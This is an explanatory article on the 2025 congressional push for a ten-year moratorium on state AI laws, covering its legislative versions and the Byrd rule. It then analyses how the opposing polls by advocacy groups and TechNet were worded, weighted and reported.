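# Polling against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

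## The proposed ban on state AI laws and what a poll about it can measure

In May and June 2025, the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Republicans had put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill of more than a thousand pages that contained much of President Trump's tax and spending program. During that time, two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, published polls in which more voters opposed the moratorium than supported it. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, published a poll in which most voters wanted a single national AI policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The moratorium's text had changed several times by then, so readers of the polls need to know which version each pollster described.

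### What the House passed

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million, largely to replace its aging computer systems with commercial AI. A subsection provided that, for ten years, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), a page by a group that opposed the measure, reproduces the full wording. States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced new or existing ones.

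The third item on that list, automated decision systems, was the broadest. It covered any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That includes a lot of software that few people would call AI.

Colorado's law requiring risk assessments for AI used in hiring, health care and housing was an obvious target of the moratorium. Another was a Wisconsin law that makes political advertisers disclose AI-generated content (described by Tuquero (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact). Utah requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a legal institute that opposed the moratorium, put the total at more than 149 existing laws in over 40 states.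 The advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 200.

The House version exempted state laws that make AI easier to deploy and any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. Republicans added the criminal exception shortly before the floor vote. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they wanted to protect enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

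People disagreed about whether general laws, such as a consumer fraud statute applied to a chatbot, would also have survived. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a leading supporter, said that states would be free to enforce laws that do not single out AI. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil found no support for that claim in the text. The bill's wording supports Weil. The House text mentioned generally applicable laws, but it joined its conditions with "and", so to survive, a law also had to have the "primary purpose and effect" of helping AI along, which a fraud statute does not have.

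### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the ban pointed to the number of state bills. State legislators filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and by early June, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 new measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was difficult to work out how to comply with 50 sets of rules. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a June 9 letter, which CFO Dive quoted, that small businesses would suffer most because they cannot afford the legal work. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that a patchwork of 50 state regimes would drive AI development abroad and that the United States would lose the AI race with China.

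Supporters also wanted time for Congress to act. Obernolte said that state legislators who have written their own frameworks "feel a creative ownership" over them, and that they had resisted a federal privacy law the year before for that reason. By this argument, a national law would become harder to pass the longer Congress let states legislate.

Opponents answered that Congress was offering no national law. Preemption is when federal law overrides or blocks state law on the same subject. The Brennan Center pointed out that Congress had preempted state laws before, in aviation and medical devices for example, but had written federal rules to replace them. Weil found partial precedents for preempting without replacing, such as the 1978 deregulation of airline fares and routes, but all of them were much narrower. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that without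 a federal plan the country would have neither state action nor a national policy to fall back on. Obernolte had conceded in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing," according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the newsletter Obsolete.

Critics of the ban also doubted that state laws formed a conflicting patchwork. Obsolete's writer asked the ban's supporters for examples of state AI laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited 57 different legal definitions of AI but no outright contradiction. That is weaker evidence than the word "conflicting" suggests, though dealing with 57 definitions still costs a small company money. Obsolete also noted that China has been catching up with the United States on AI despite regulating it far more strictly.

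Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigned against the moratorium, agreed with its supporters that preemption could in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance. A voter could likewise favor a national standard but oppose a ban on state laws that came without one.

### Why the Senate turned a ban into a condition

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation avoids that requirement. Congress adopts a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The committees draft their parts, and the budget committees assemble the bill. The Senate may then debate it for only 20 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process*, so no vote to end debate is needed and a simple majority can pass it.

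Budget reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which the Senate adopted in the 1980s to keep unrelated policy out of them. Any senator may object that a provision is "extraneous". The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on procedure, and waiving the rule or overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. In practice, the parliamentarian reviews the draft with both parties' staff beforehand, and the majority usually removes or rewrites any provisions that fail.

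The Congressional Research Service, in *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), lists six tests, two of which mattered here. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, or the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. Its budget effect also must not be "merely incidental" to its policy effect, a test that depends on the relative size of the two effects. In 2015 the parliamentarian advised that Republicans could not use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that Americans hold health insurance. Repeal would have saved well over $100 billion, but the change in policy far outweighed the savings. Republicans instead cut the tax penalty for going uninsured to zero, which passed the test, although critics called the two policies equivalent.

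The House moratorium had a worse problem than the insurance repeal because barring states from enforcing their own laws does not directly spend or raise federal money. Its only link to the budget was the $500 million for the Commerce Department's computers, and Weil thought it absurd to call a nationwide ban on state regulation a necessary condition of that purchase.

On June 5 Cruz's committee released a different version. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to help states extend internet service, and allowed the new money to pay for AI infrastructure. States that enforced AI laws would be ineligible. Rules about who may receive a grant are standard "terms and conditions", so the moratorium now had a budgetary purpose, at least on paper. The text in the Transparency Coalition's *New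 version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) also lacks the House's exception for criminal penalties.

The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025), welcomed a pause on state AI laws but warned that the new plan to tie it to broadband grants could damage both AI and broadband policy. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, argued that the draft still contained a flat ban, because one subsection forbade every "eligible entity" to enforce AI laws, and every state is an eligible entity whether or not it takes the new money.

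### $500 million or $42 billion

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, nevertheless cleared the provision. Senate Democrats announced the ruling on June 21, and it meant the moratorium could pass by a simple majority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). The ruling did not settle how much money a state would risk by keeping its AI laws.

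Cruz released revised text on June 25 and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from Cruz's side, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it chose to accept a share of the new $500 million. Cruz's office added that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this reading and that the government had already committed all the older BEAD money.

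Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text held the entire program hostage. Her staff used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The federal government had committed $317 million to the state, but Utah had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Under the revised text, they argued, Utah could not pass that money on until it certified that it would not enforce its AI laws, even if it sought no money from the new fund.

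Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, took a position between the two senators' in *The AI Moratorium*. They agreed with Cruz that the clause on new grants covered only new money. But another clause let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium, no matter when the state had received them. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could therefore lose its whole broadband grant. A state that accepted nothing faced less risk, but if Commerce withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the money back. On this reading, which is the most convincing of the three, Cruz's word "voluntary" correctly described entry into the program but was misleading about how much a state could lose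 by entering.

MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, met Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of June 25, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that MacDonough wanted the provision rewritten. Cruz's office would not discuss the meeting. On June 27, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), Democrats announced MacDonough's finding that the provision complied with the Byrd rule so long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million.

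A pollster could thus have fairly described the moratorium as a flat ban in late May and as a condition on federal grants in late June. Few respondents would have known the difference. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the House bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. On a subject this obscure, a poll mostly measures how people react to the description they just read. That reaction indicates how the public might respond once it learned of the proposal, but it is weaker evidence of an opinion people already held.

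### Terms for reading the polls

Political polls usually question either registered voters or likely voters. Registered voters are people who are on the electoral rolls or say they are. Likely voters are a smaller group whom the pollster expects to vote because of their past turnout or stated intentions, and they tend to be older and more interested in politics. Two polls can differ by a few points just because one questioned registered voters and the other questioned likely voters.

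Many pollsters recruit from online opt-in panels, whose members signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards, rather than being drawn at random from the population. To compensate, pollsters weight the answers. If people without a college degree make up 60% of voters but only 48% of a sample, the pollster counts each of their answers 1.25 times. Weighting corrects only for the traits a pollster measures and chooses to adjust. People who take online surveys for rewards may well be more at ease with technology than other voters of the same age, party and schooling, which matters in a poll about AI.

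The margin of error is the most that a poll's figure should differ from the true figure through random sampling alone, 95 times in 100. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is near 50%, this is about 0.98/√*n*, so a sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3.1 percentage points, and halving that takes 4,000 people. Subgroups have larger margins, about 5.7 points for 300 Republicans in such a sample. The gap between support and opposition is also less certain than either figure, because one respondent switching sides changes the gap by two people. When nearly everyone picks a side, the gap's margin is nearly double that of either share.

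The formula assumes a random sample, so for an opt-in panel the margin is a rough guide at best. Uneven weights widen the margin further. The margin also doesn't account for the wording of the question, which can move a result by far more than three points. To check the wording, a reader needs the toplines, the document in which a pollster publishes the exact questions and the overall results. A press release may report that voters oppose "the moratorium", while the toplines show what description they read before answering and whether they could answer "not sure".

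## What the two opposition polls asked and found

Both groups that published polls against the moratorium had already come out against it. Common Sense Media reviews films, apps and other media for parents and campaigns for online safety rules for children. On May 12, its founder, James Steyer, accused the committee that drafted the House proposal of putting industry interests over children's safety (Common Sense Media, *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years*, 2025). On May 21, while its pollster was interviewing voters, the group helped lead 77 organizations in asking congressional leaders to reject the moratorium (Common Sense Media, 2025).

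The pollster was Echelon Insights, which Patrick Ruffini and Kristen Soltis Anderson founded. Ruffini had held senior roles at the Republican National Committee and under President George W. Bush, according to Echelon Insights' *Patrick Ruffini*. Anderson is a Republican pollster who advises companies and officials on "polling and messaging strategy", according to Georgetown University's *Kristen Soltis Anderson*. So Republicans could not easily dismiss the results as a Democratic firm's work. The sponsor still had influence, because a client usually decides what to ask about and which results to publicize.

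The Institute for Family Studies is a think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia, that studies marriage, family life and children's welfare. It commissioned its poll from YouGov, an online polling company. Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey wrote up the results in the institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). They said they were not trying to argue the case, but they listed state laws that the moratorium would block, such as Utah's ban on advertising by mental health chatbots, and quoted their colleagues' criticism that the provision failed to protect children.

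### The direct questions

Echelon interviewed 1,022 voters from May 20 to May 22, the day of the House vote. A week later, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reported that 59% opposed including a provision in the budget bill that would preempt state AI regulation for ten years. According to Mahoning Matters' news report *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*, 25% supported it, leaving 16% who took neither side. Republicans opposed the provision by 50% to 31%.

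On June 18, YouGov questioned 763 people who had voted in 2024, and the institute published the results on June 25. YouGov asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", with "not sure" as an option. Of the respondents, 36% were strongly opposed and 19% somewhat opposed, while 11% were somewhat in favor and 7% strongly in favor. The remaining 27% were not sure. The institute's "3-to-1 margin" is the ratio of the 55% opposed to the 18% in favor, which leaves out those who were not sure.

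Among Kamala Harris voters, 65% opposed the moratorium, compared with 44% of Trump voters. (A clumsy sentence in the Institute for Family Studies' press release makes the 65% look like support, but the full article shows that it was opposition.) Among Trump voters, opponents fell short of a majority but led supporters by more than 20 points, so fewer than 24% supported the moratorium and about a third or more were unsure.

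YouGov had also asked about the ban a month earlier, in *Policy Support* (2025), a survey that lists no outside sponsor. Between May 19 and 21, 1,149 adult citizens gave their views on 15 proposals, including "Banning U.S. states from regulating artificial intelligence for the next 10 years". Respondents opposed the ban by 56% to 18%, and Republicans opposed it by 55% to 21%. Republicans supported accepting a luxury jet from Qatar for the president's use by 52% to 28%, so they were not simply rejecting every proposal.

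| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Oppose | Support | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, no sponsor named | May 19–21 | 1,149 adult citizens | 56% | 18% | 27% |
| Echelon for Common Sense Media | May 20–22 | 1,022 voters | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| YouGov for the Institute for Family Studies | June 18 | 763 voters from 2024 | 55% | 18% | 27% |

The unsponsored survey is the best check on the advocacy groups' two polls. Its figure for opposition is within three points of the figure in each, so slanted wording does not seem to have produced their main result.

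Support varied more and was highest in Echelon's poll, possibly because its question mentioned the budget bill. Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Oppose GOP Budget Bill* (2025) found that Republicans supported that bill 67% to 10% in June, so those who learned that the moratorium was part of it had some reason to favor the moratorium. Echelon may also have made it harder to give no opinion.

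Results for smaller groups are less dependable. The institute reported that voters aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium by more than 7 to 1, with 70% against. In YouGov's May survey, adults under 30 opposed it by only about 2 to 1, the narrowest gap of any age group. The two surveys used different age groups, and one covered only people who had voted, but those differences hardly explain such a contrast. Fewer than 10% of the institute's younger voters supported the moratorium, so a few more supporters would have lowered its ratio a lot.

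In both YouGov surveys, 67% of respondents in the top income bracket opposed the moratorium, while poorer respondents were more often unsure. In the institute's poll, support stayed between 18% and 20% across income brackets.

### Why 81% agreement was not 81% opposition

The most striking figure in Common Sense Media's announcement, 81% agreement, came from a different kind of question. Echelon asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement that advances in AI are exciting but carry risks and that, with things moving so fast, "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Only 11% disagreed, and 78% of Republicans agreed.

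The wording gave people several reasons to say yes. Someone who found AI exciting, or risky, could agree with the first half and pay little attention to the second. "Force" and "sit on the sidelines" made the moratorium sound unreasonable, and the statement contained no argument for it, such as the cost to a small company of following 50 sets of rules. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, because agreeing is polite and takes less thought than working out an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Pollsters can reduce the problem by offering two opposing statements and asking which is closer to the respondent's view.

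In Echelon's poll, 81% of respondents agreed with the statement but only 59% opposed the moratorium, so at least 22% agreed with the statement without opposing the moratorium. Some even supported it. The 81% who agreed with the statement and the 25% who supported the moratorium add up to 106%, so at least 6% of respondents must have done both. At least 9% of Republicans did both, which is more than a quarter of the Republicans who supported the moratorium.

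In June, 69% of voters in TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) also agreed with a statement on the other side, which opposed a "patchwork" of state laws. If both polls' samples represented the same electorate, at least half of voters would have agreed with both statements. This overlap does not prove that people were agreeing out of habit, because a voter can consistently dislike both a patchwork and a ban. But neither percentage can be treated as a count of one side's supporters.

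Some accounts nevertheless treated the 81% as opposition. A blog post, *A Dangerous Disconnect* (2025), said that 81% of registered voters "oppose a proposed 10-year moratorium", 22 points more than Echelon found. Common Sense Media's own announcement kept the two results separate. The group's later petition announcement, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, cited agreement with the "sidelines" statement as evidence of serious concern about the moratorium, a looser claim that a hurried reader could easily mistake for outright opposition.

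Echelon also tested similar statements. According to Mahoning Matters, 77% agreed that states should have the right to make laws about technology and that Congress should not take that right away, and 81% agreed that Congress should not ban state laws protecting children's safety and privacy online. These look like message tests, which campaigns use to find out which arguments people like. Common Sense Media learned from the results that states' rights and child safety were both popular arguments, but they are a poor measure of how many people opposed the moratorium.

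### What voters wanted instead

Echelon also found that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. This result is more informative than the 81% because it concerns who should regulate, the question the moratorium raised. But it doesn't show how voters would divide the work between the two. Someone who wants both might favor a federal floor (a national minimum that states may exceed), or might want Congress to set the main rules and leave the states a small role.

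When asked whom they trusted more to regulate AI appropriately, 53% chose state and local leaders and 15% chose lawmakers in Washington. About a third chose neither. People who trust their state more have a reason to oppose the moratorium, but they could still want a national law, since people often accept federal rules from a Congress they do not much like.

The finding most relevant to senators was that 52% of voters said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, while 15% said more likely. Many of the 52% probably opposed the bill anyway, since a June Quinnipiac University poll found registered voters against it by 53% to 27%. Someone who was never going to support the bill can still answer "less likely" to express dislike of the moratorium. To show that the moratorium reduced support for the bill, a pollster would have needed to describe the bill with the moratorium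 to half the sample and without it to the other half, and compare the answers.

### Whether the Republican gap could be chance

For 1,022 people, the formula given earlier gives a margin of error of 0.98/√1,022, or about 3.1 points. Mahoning Matters reported a margin of 3.4 points. Uneven weights probably explain the difference.

YouGov published enough detail to show how this works. The weights in its May survey averaged one and had a standard deviation of 0.819. A common approximation divides the number of respondents by one plus the square of that deviation:

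1,149 / (1 + 0.819²) ≈ 688

Weighting reduced the effective size of YouGov's sample from 1,149 people to about 688, which gives the 3.7-point margin of error that YouGov reported (0.98/√688). Without the adjustment for weighting, the margin would have been 2.9 points. The Texas Politics Project's *Texas Statewide Survey* (2025), a June poll of 1,200 registered voters, lists a margin of 2.83 points before the adjustment and 3.47 after it.

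Echelon's margin of error of 3.4 points corresponds to an effective sample of (0.98/0.034)², or about 830 people, so weighting reduced the poll's effective sample by roughly a fifth. This barely matters for the main result, in which opponents led by 34 points, but it matters more for the result among Republicans, who were only part of the sample.

Common Sense Media's announcement does not say how many Republicans Echelon interviewed. In YouGov's May survey, 346 of the 1,133 people who answered the AI question were Republicans, or about 31%. If Echelon's share was the same, it interviewed about 312, worth roughly 254 after weighting. For two answers to one question, with shares *p* and *q*, the margin on the gap between them is:

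1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.50, *q* at 0.31 and *n* at 254, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points. The 19-point gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 30 points, and opponents stay ahead throughout that range. Chance alone could plausibly explain the gap only if Echelon had interviewed just 100 or so Republicans, a tenth of its sample, which is very unlikely in a national poll of voters.

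Echelon's poll shows that more Republicans opposed the moratorium than supported it, which is how Common Sense Media put it. YouGov's poll a day earlier strengthens that conclusion, with Republicans opposed 55% to 21%. Echelon's poll cannot show whether most Republicans were opposed, because its 50% figure has a margin of error of about six points, on the same assumptions.

The institute gave no margin of error for its poll. The formula for a simple random sample gives 3.5 points for 763 people, or about 4.6 if the weights were as uneven as in YouGov's May survey. The larger figure implies a margin of about seven points on the 37-point gap between opposition and support.

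### Question order and the changing bill

Echelon's survey included other questions that could have influenced answers to the direct question about the moratorium. In it, 93% of voters said they were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI-generated content, and 86% preferred an approach that protects children online to one that mostly avoids regulation for the sake of growth. If these questions came first, respondents would have had children's safety in mind when they were asked about the moratorium. Common Sense Media's press release lists these results first, but the survey may have asked the questions in a different order.

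The other polls suggest that worries about children had little effect, if any, on Echelon's result. Of the respondents who took a side, about 70% opposed the moratorium in Echelon's poll, compared with about 75% in each of YouGov's. If the effect had been strong, opposition should have been higher in Echelon's poll.

The kind of voter Echelon polled is also unclear. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) calls the respondents "likely voters" in one place and "registered voters" in another, while the original announcement calls them only "voters". The difference between these groups is very unlikely to be large enough to reverse a 34-point lead.

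A bigger limitation is that the bill kept changing. Echelon's description matched the House version, but Cruz's broadband version was almost two weeks old by the time YouGov interviewed voters for the institute. Toscano and Bailey acknowledged the change in their article, but the question they reported did not mention it.

Neither poll can show how the funding condition would have changed voters' views. They might have disliked the conditional version less, because a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money, or more, once they heard that their state could lose broadband funding.

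Neither pollster tested the last version of the moratorium. Senators Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released it on the night of June 29, according to Common Sense Media (2025), which rejected it the next day. Both polls had asked voters about a ten-year ban, but this version cut the period to five years, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

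## Why an industry poll seemed to show the opposite

Morning Consult polled 2,065 registered voters online for TechNet, a group whose member companies would have had fewer laws to follow under the moratorium. The poll ran on June 3 and 4, 2025, ending the day before Senator Cruz's committee released its version of the moratorium. Linda Moore (2025), TechNet's chief executive, cited the results in an article supporting the moratorium.

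### A choice without "don't know"

Morning Consult asked voters which of two arrangements they would prefer, "even if neither is exactly right". They chose a "single national development policy around artificial intelligence" over "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" by 71% to 29%. After nine more questions, Morning Consult offered the same choice again, and the split was 76% to 24%. TechNet used the second result in its headline findings.

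The nine questions in between mostly contained arguments for a national policy. Respondents read that state legislatures had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, that this "fragmented system" might help China, and that startups would struggle under conflicting laws. The only argument for state regulation was half a sentence giving the view that federal regulation is too slow. But support for the national policy rose only about four points, so these arguments cannot explain most of its lead.

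The lack of a "don't know" option matters more. Respondents had that option on each of the survey's seven agree-or-disagree items, and between 17% and 23% took it. The item directly before the first forced choice stated that a single national standard would help America set standards for the rest of the world, and 22% had no opinion. On the next question, everyone had to pick a side. If a fifth of each side had answered "don't know" instead, the result would have been about 57% to 23%, which is still a majority but a much smaller one.

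No question mentioned a ten-year ban, the budget bill, or the fact that Congress had no national standard ready to replace the state laws. Respondents could reasonably have assumed that a "national policy" would contain some rules, but the moratorium contained none.

The choice was also about *developing* AI, whereas the moratorium covered its use as well, including software that screens job applicants. Voters may treat the two differently. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reported that 62% of voters in a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

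### Where TechNet's summary went beyond the questions

According to TechNet's summary, 69% of voters agreed that states and localities "do not have the capacity or technical knowledge" to spot security weaknesses that their own AI rules might cause. The statement in the survey was that state and local authorities "may not" have the knowledge to identify vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards". It did not suggest that state laws might create vulnerabilities. Someone could easily agree that national security is a federal job and still think California is able to regulate chatbots.

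The summary also reported that 69% thought a patchwork of state laws would "entrench big AI developers". Those respondents had agreed that keeping up with 50 changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. That statement did not mention big developers, and none of the questions used the word "patchwork". TechNet's inference that large companies would gain an advantage is reasonable, but the voters did not make it. In the closest item, 68% agreed that a national standard was important so that startups could compete with bigger companies.

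TechNet (2025) repeated both claims in its press release. Moore went further and wrote that nearly seven in ten voters thought states lacked the expertise "to regulate AI effectively", although Morning Consult had not asked them that. When TechNet ran the survey again that November, the summary in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) restored the words "may not" but still shortened "national security standards" to "security standards".

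### How both results could be true

Moore argued that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a national framework. The framework could leave states room to deal with high-risk consumer uses of AI where the law had gaps. If the moratorium was a step toward national rules, it was fair to ask voters whether they wanted those rules, and their answer arguably matters more in the long run than their opinion of the moratorium. YouGov's question for the Institute for Family Studies had the opposite omission, because it described blocking the states for ten years but gave no reason for it.

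Moore's defense misdescribes the moratorium. The House text blocked most consumer protections aimed at AI and did not require Congress to write a framework. Moore called it a moratorium on "new state-level laws", but it also covered existing ones.

A voter could want national rules and still oppose the moratorium. Someone who would like Congress to regulate chatbots nationwide may well want Utah to enforce its own chatbot law in the meantime. If 71% of voters preferred a national policy and 55% opposed the moratorium, as in the institute's June poll, then at least 26% held both views, assuming that both samples represented the electorate.

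Later polls help test this explanation, because sponsors commissioned new questions when Congress and the White House tried again to block state AI laws. Opinion had changed little by November 2025. That month, Morning Consult put TechNet's choice to 1,978 registered voters and again got 71%, rising to 75% by the end of the survey. For the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, YouGov asked voters about "Congress adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block state regulation. They opposed it by 57% to 19%, almost the same as in June.

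In December, about three weeks after its second poll for TechNet, Morning Consult polled 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies and opposes preemption. It again asked voters which view came closer to their own, "even if neither is exactly right". In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, 24% said the country should prohibit such laws so that companies don't face a patchwork of rules, and 18% were not sure.

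The same firm had thus found large majorities of the same kind of voters supporting what looked like opposite policies. The December question had its own slant. It began with the news that President Trump had signed an order restricting state AI laws, and it followed a question about whether a White House dinner had given technology companies "undue influence". But it included one reason for each side, a "not sure" answer, and a statement that one of the options meant prohibiting state laws.

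### Federal floor or federal ceiling

Morning Consult didn't specify in either question what states could do once Congress had passed a national standard. States could add stricter rules if the standard were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. TechNet's "single national development policy" sounds more like a ceiling, but respondents could have had either in mind.

Demand Progress, an advocacy group, asked voters directly whether they preferred a floor or a ceiling. The group was hardly neutral, since it had led more than 250 organizations in urging Congress not to ban state AI laws (Demand Progress' *Poll*, 2025). Its pollster, Tavern Research, surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on November 24 and 25, 2025. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 53% chose a floor, 34% chose a ceiling, and 13% were not sure. Democrats and independents preferred the floor by at least two to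 one, but Republicans preferred the ceiling by 46% to 38%.

Republicans had leaned the other way earlier in the same survey, when 47% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 41% said they should not. Directly after the floor-or-ceiling question, Tavern asked about a federal standard that included transparency requirements for major AI companies. This time, Republicans favored letting states add their own rules, 44% to 40%.

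Party loyalty may explain part of the first switch. Between the first two questions, Tavern told respondents three times that Republicans wanted to block state AI laws and that Democrats were resisting. That would tend to make Republicans favor the ceiling. Party loyalty does not explain the switch back, because Republicans had already read the same descriptions by then. The last question used the phrase "minimum standard", which may have made additional state rules sound more natural.

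The Republican leads are also small enough that they could be sampling error. Only 1,529 people answered the floor-or-ceiling question, about two-thirds of the original sample. If a third of them were Republicans and the weights were as uneven as the poll's overall margin of 2.4 points implies, the margin of error on the eight-point gap is about nine points. The leads of six and four points on the other two questions are no more reliable. The safest reading is that Republicans were closely divided and that a question's wording could put either side ahead.

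The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked about timing instead, which is closer to what was at stake in the moratorium. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules without that limit, 16% would not let them regulate AI, and 14% were not sure. Republicans answered much like the full sample, at 47%, 20%, 20% and 13% respectively.

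The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it presented the survey as evidence of demand for binding AI rules. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) added 50% to 20% and concluded that 70% wanted states to keep some authority, at least for now. TechNet could just as correctly add 50% to 16% and say that 66% did not want states to go on regulating indefinitely. Both totals include the same 50% of voters, who belong with the opponents of the 2025 moratorium because it came without a federal law.

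Those voters might accept a bill that did contain federal rules. But the phrase "until Congress passes federal legislation" leaves unclear whether states would then have to stop regulating AI altogether or only where their laws conflicted with the federal one. A middle option also tends to attract people without a firm view.

By then Representative Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were proposing federal legislation that would block some state laws. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that in May polls of their districts, 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed efforts to "weaken" state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Few people will say they want weaker protection from a catastrophe, so the results are a poor guide to what those voters would think of the federal rules offered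 in exchange.

### Who should take the lead

The best independent check on TechNet's result is a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no evident stake in the legislation. The survey's pollster recruits panel members by random sampling, while many online polls use opt-in panels. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between February 17 and March 20, 2026, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said state governments should and 33% were not sure.

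Excluding people who were not sure, Annenberg's split is about 78% to 22%, very close to TechNet's 76% to 24%. So TechNet seems to have been about right on the balance among people with an opinion. But it was wrong to claim in November that "the vast majority of Americans" wanted a single national policy. A third of the public may have had no view.

People who want the federal government to lead on AI regulation may also want states to keep regulating it. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that let registered voters assign responsibility for regulating AI to more than one body, 51% gave a great deal of responsibility to the federal government and 39% gave a great deal to the states (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

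Voters also favored a national policy more than the institutions that would have to make it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an earlier Fox News poll in which registered voters split on who should oversee AI: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Even in TechNet's own November survey, only 49% wanted Congress to decide on AI laws. On that question respondents could answer "don't know", and 21% did.

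### Which results depended on the wording

The table gives the main questions. For the Institute for Family Studies, the last column shows Trump voters rather than Republicans.

| Poll | Sample | Question | All respondents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | 2,065 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | National 71%, states 29%; later 76% and 24%; no "don't know" | Similar, according to TechNet |
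| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | Same choice | National 71%, states 29%; later 75% and 25%; no "don't know" | National 76% (second time) |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | About 1,000 | A provision in a military spending bill "that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | Oppose 57%, support 19%, not sure 24% | Oppose 43%, support 25%, not sure 32% |
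| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Whether states "should be allowed to make their own laws" on AI | Yes 52%, no 35%, not sure 12% | Yes 47%, no 41%, not sure 11% |
| Demand Progress, same survey | 1,529 of them | "Minimum federal standard" that states may exceed, or "single national standard" that they may not | Floor 53%, ceiling 34%, not sure 13% | Floor 38%, ceiling 46%, not sure 16% |
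| Demand Progress, same survey | 1,468 of them | Whether states should still add rules if Congress passes a standard | Yes 56%, no 31%, not sure 14% | Yes 44%, no 40%, not sure 16% |
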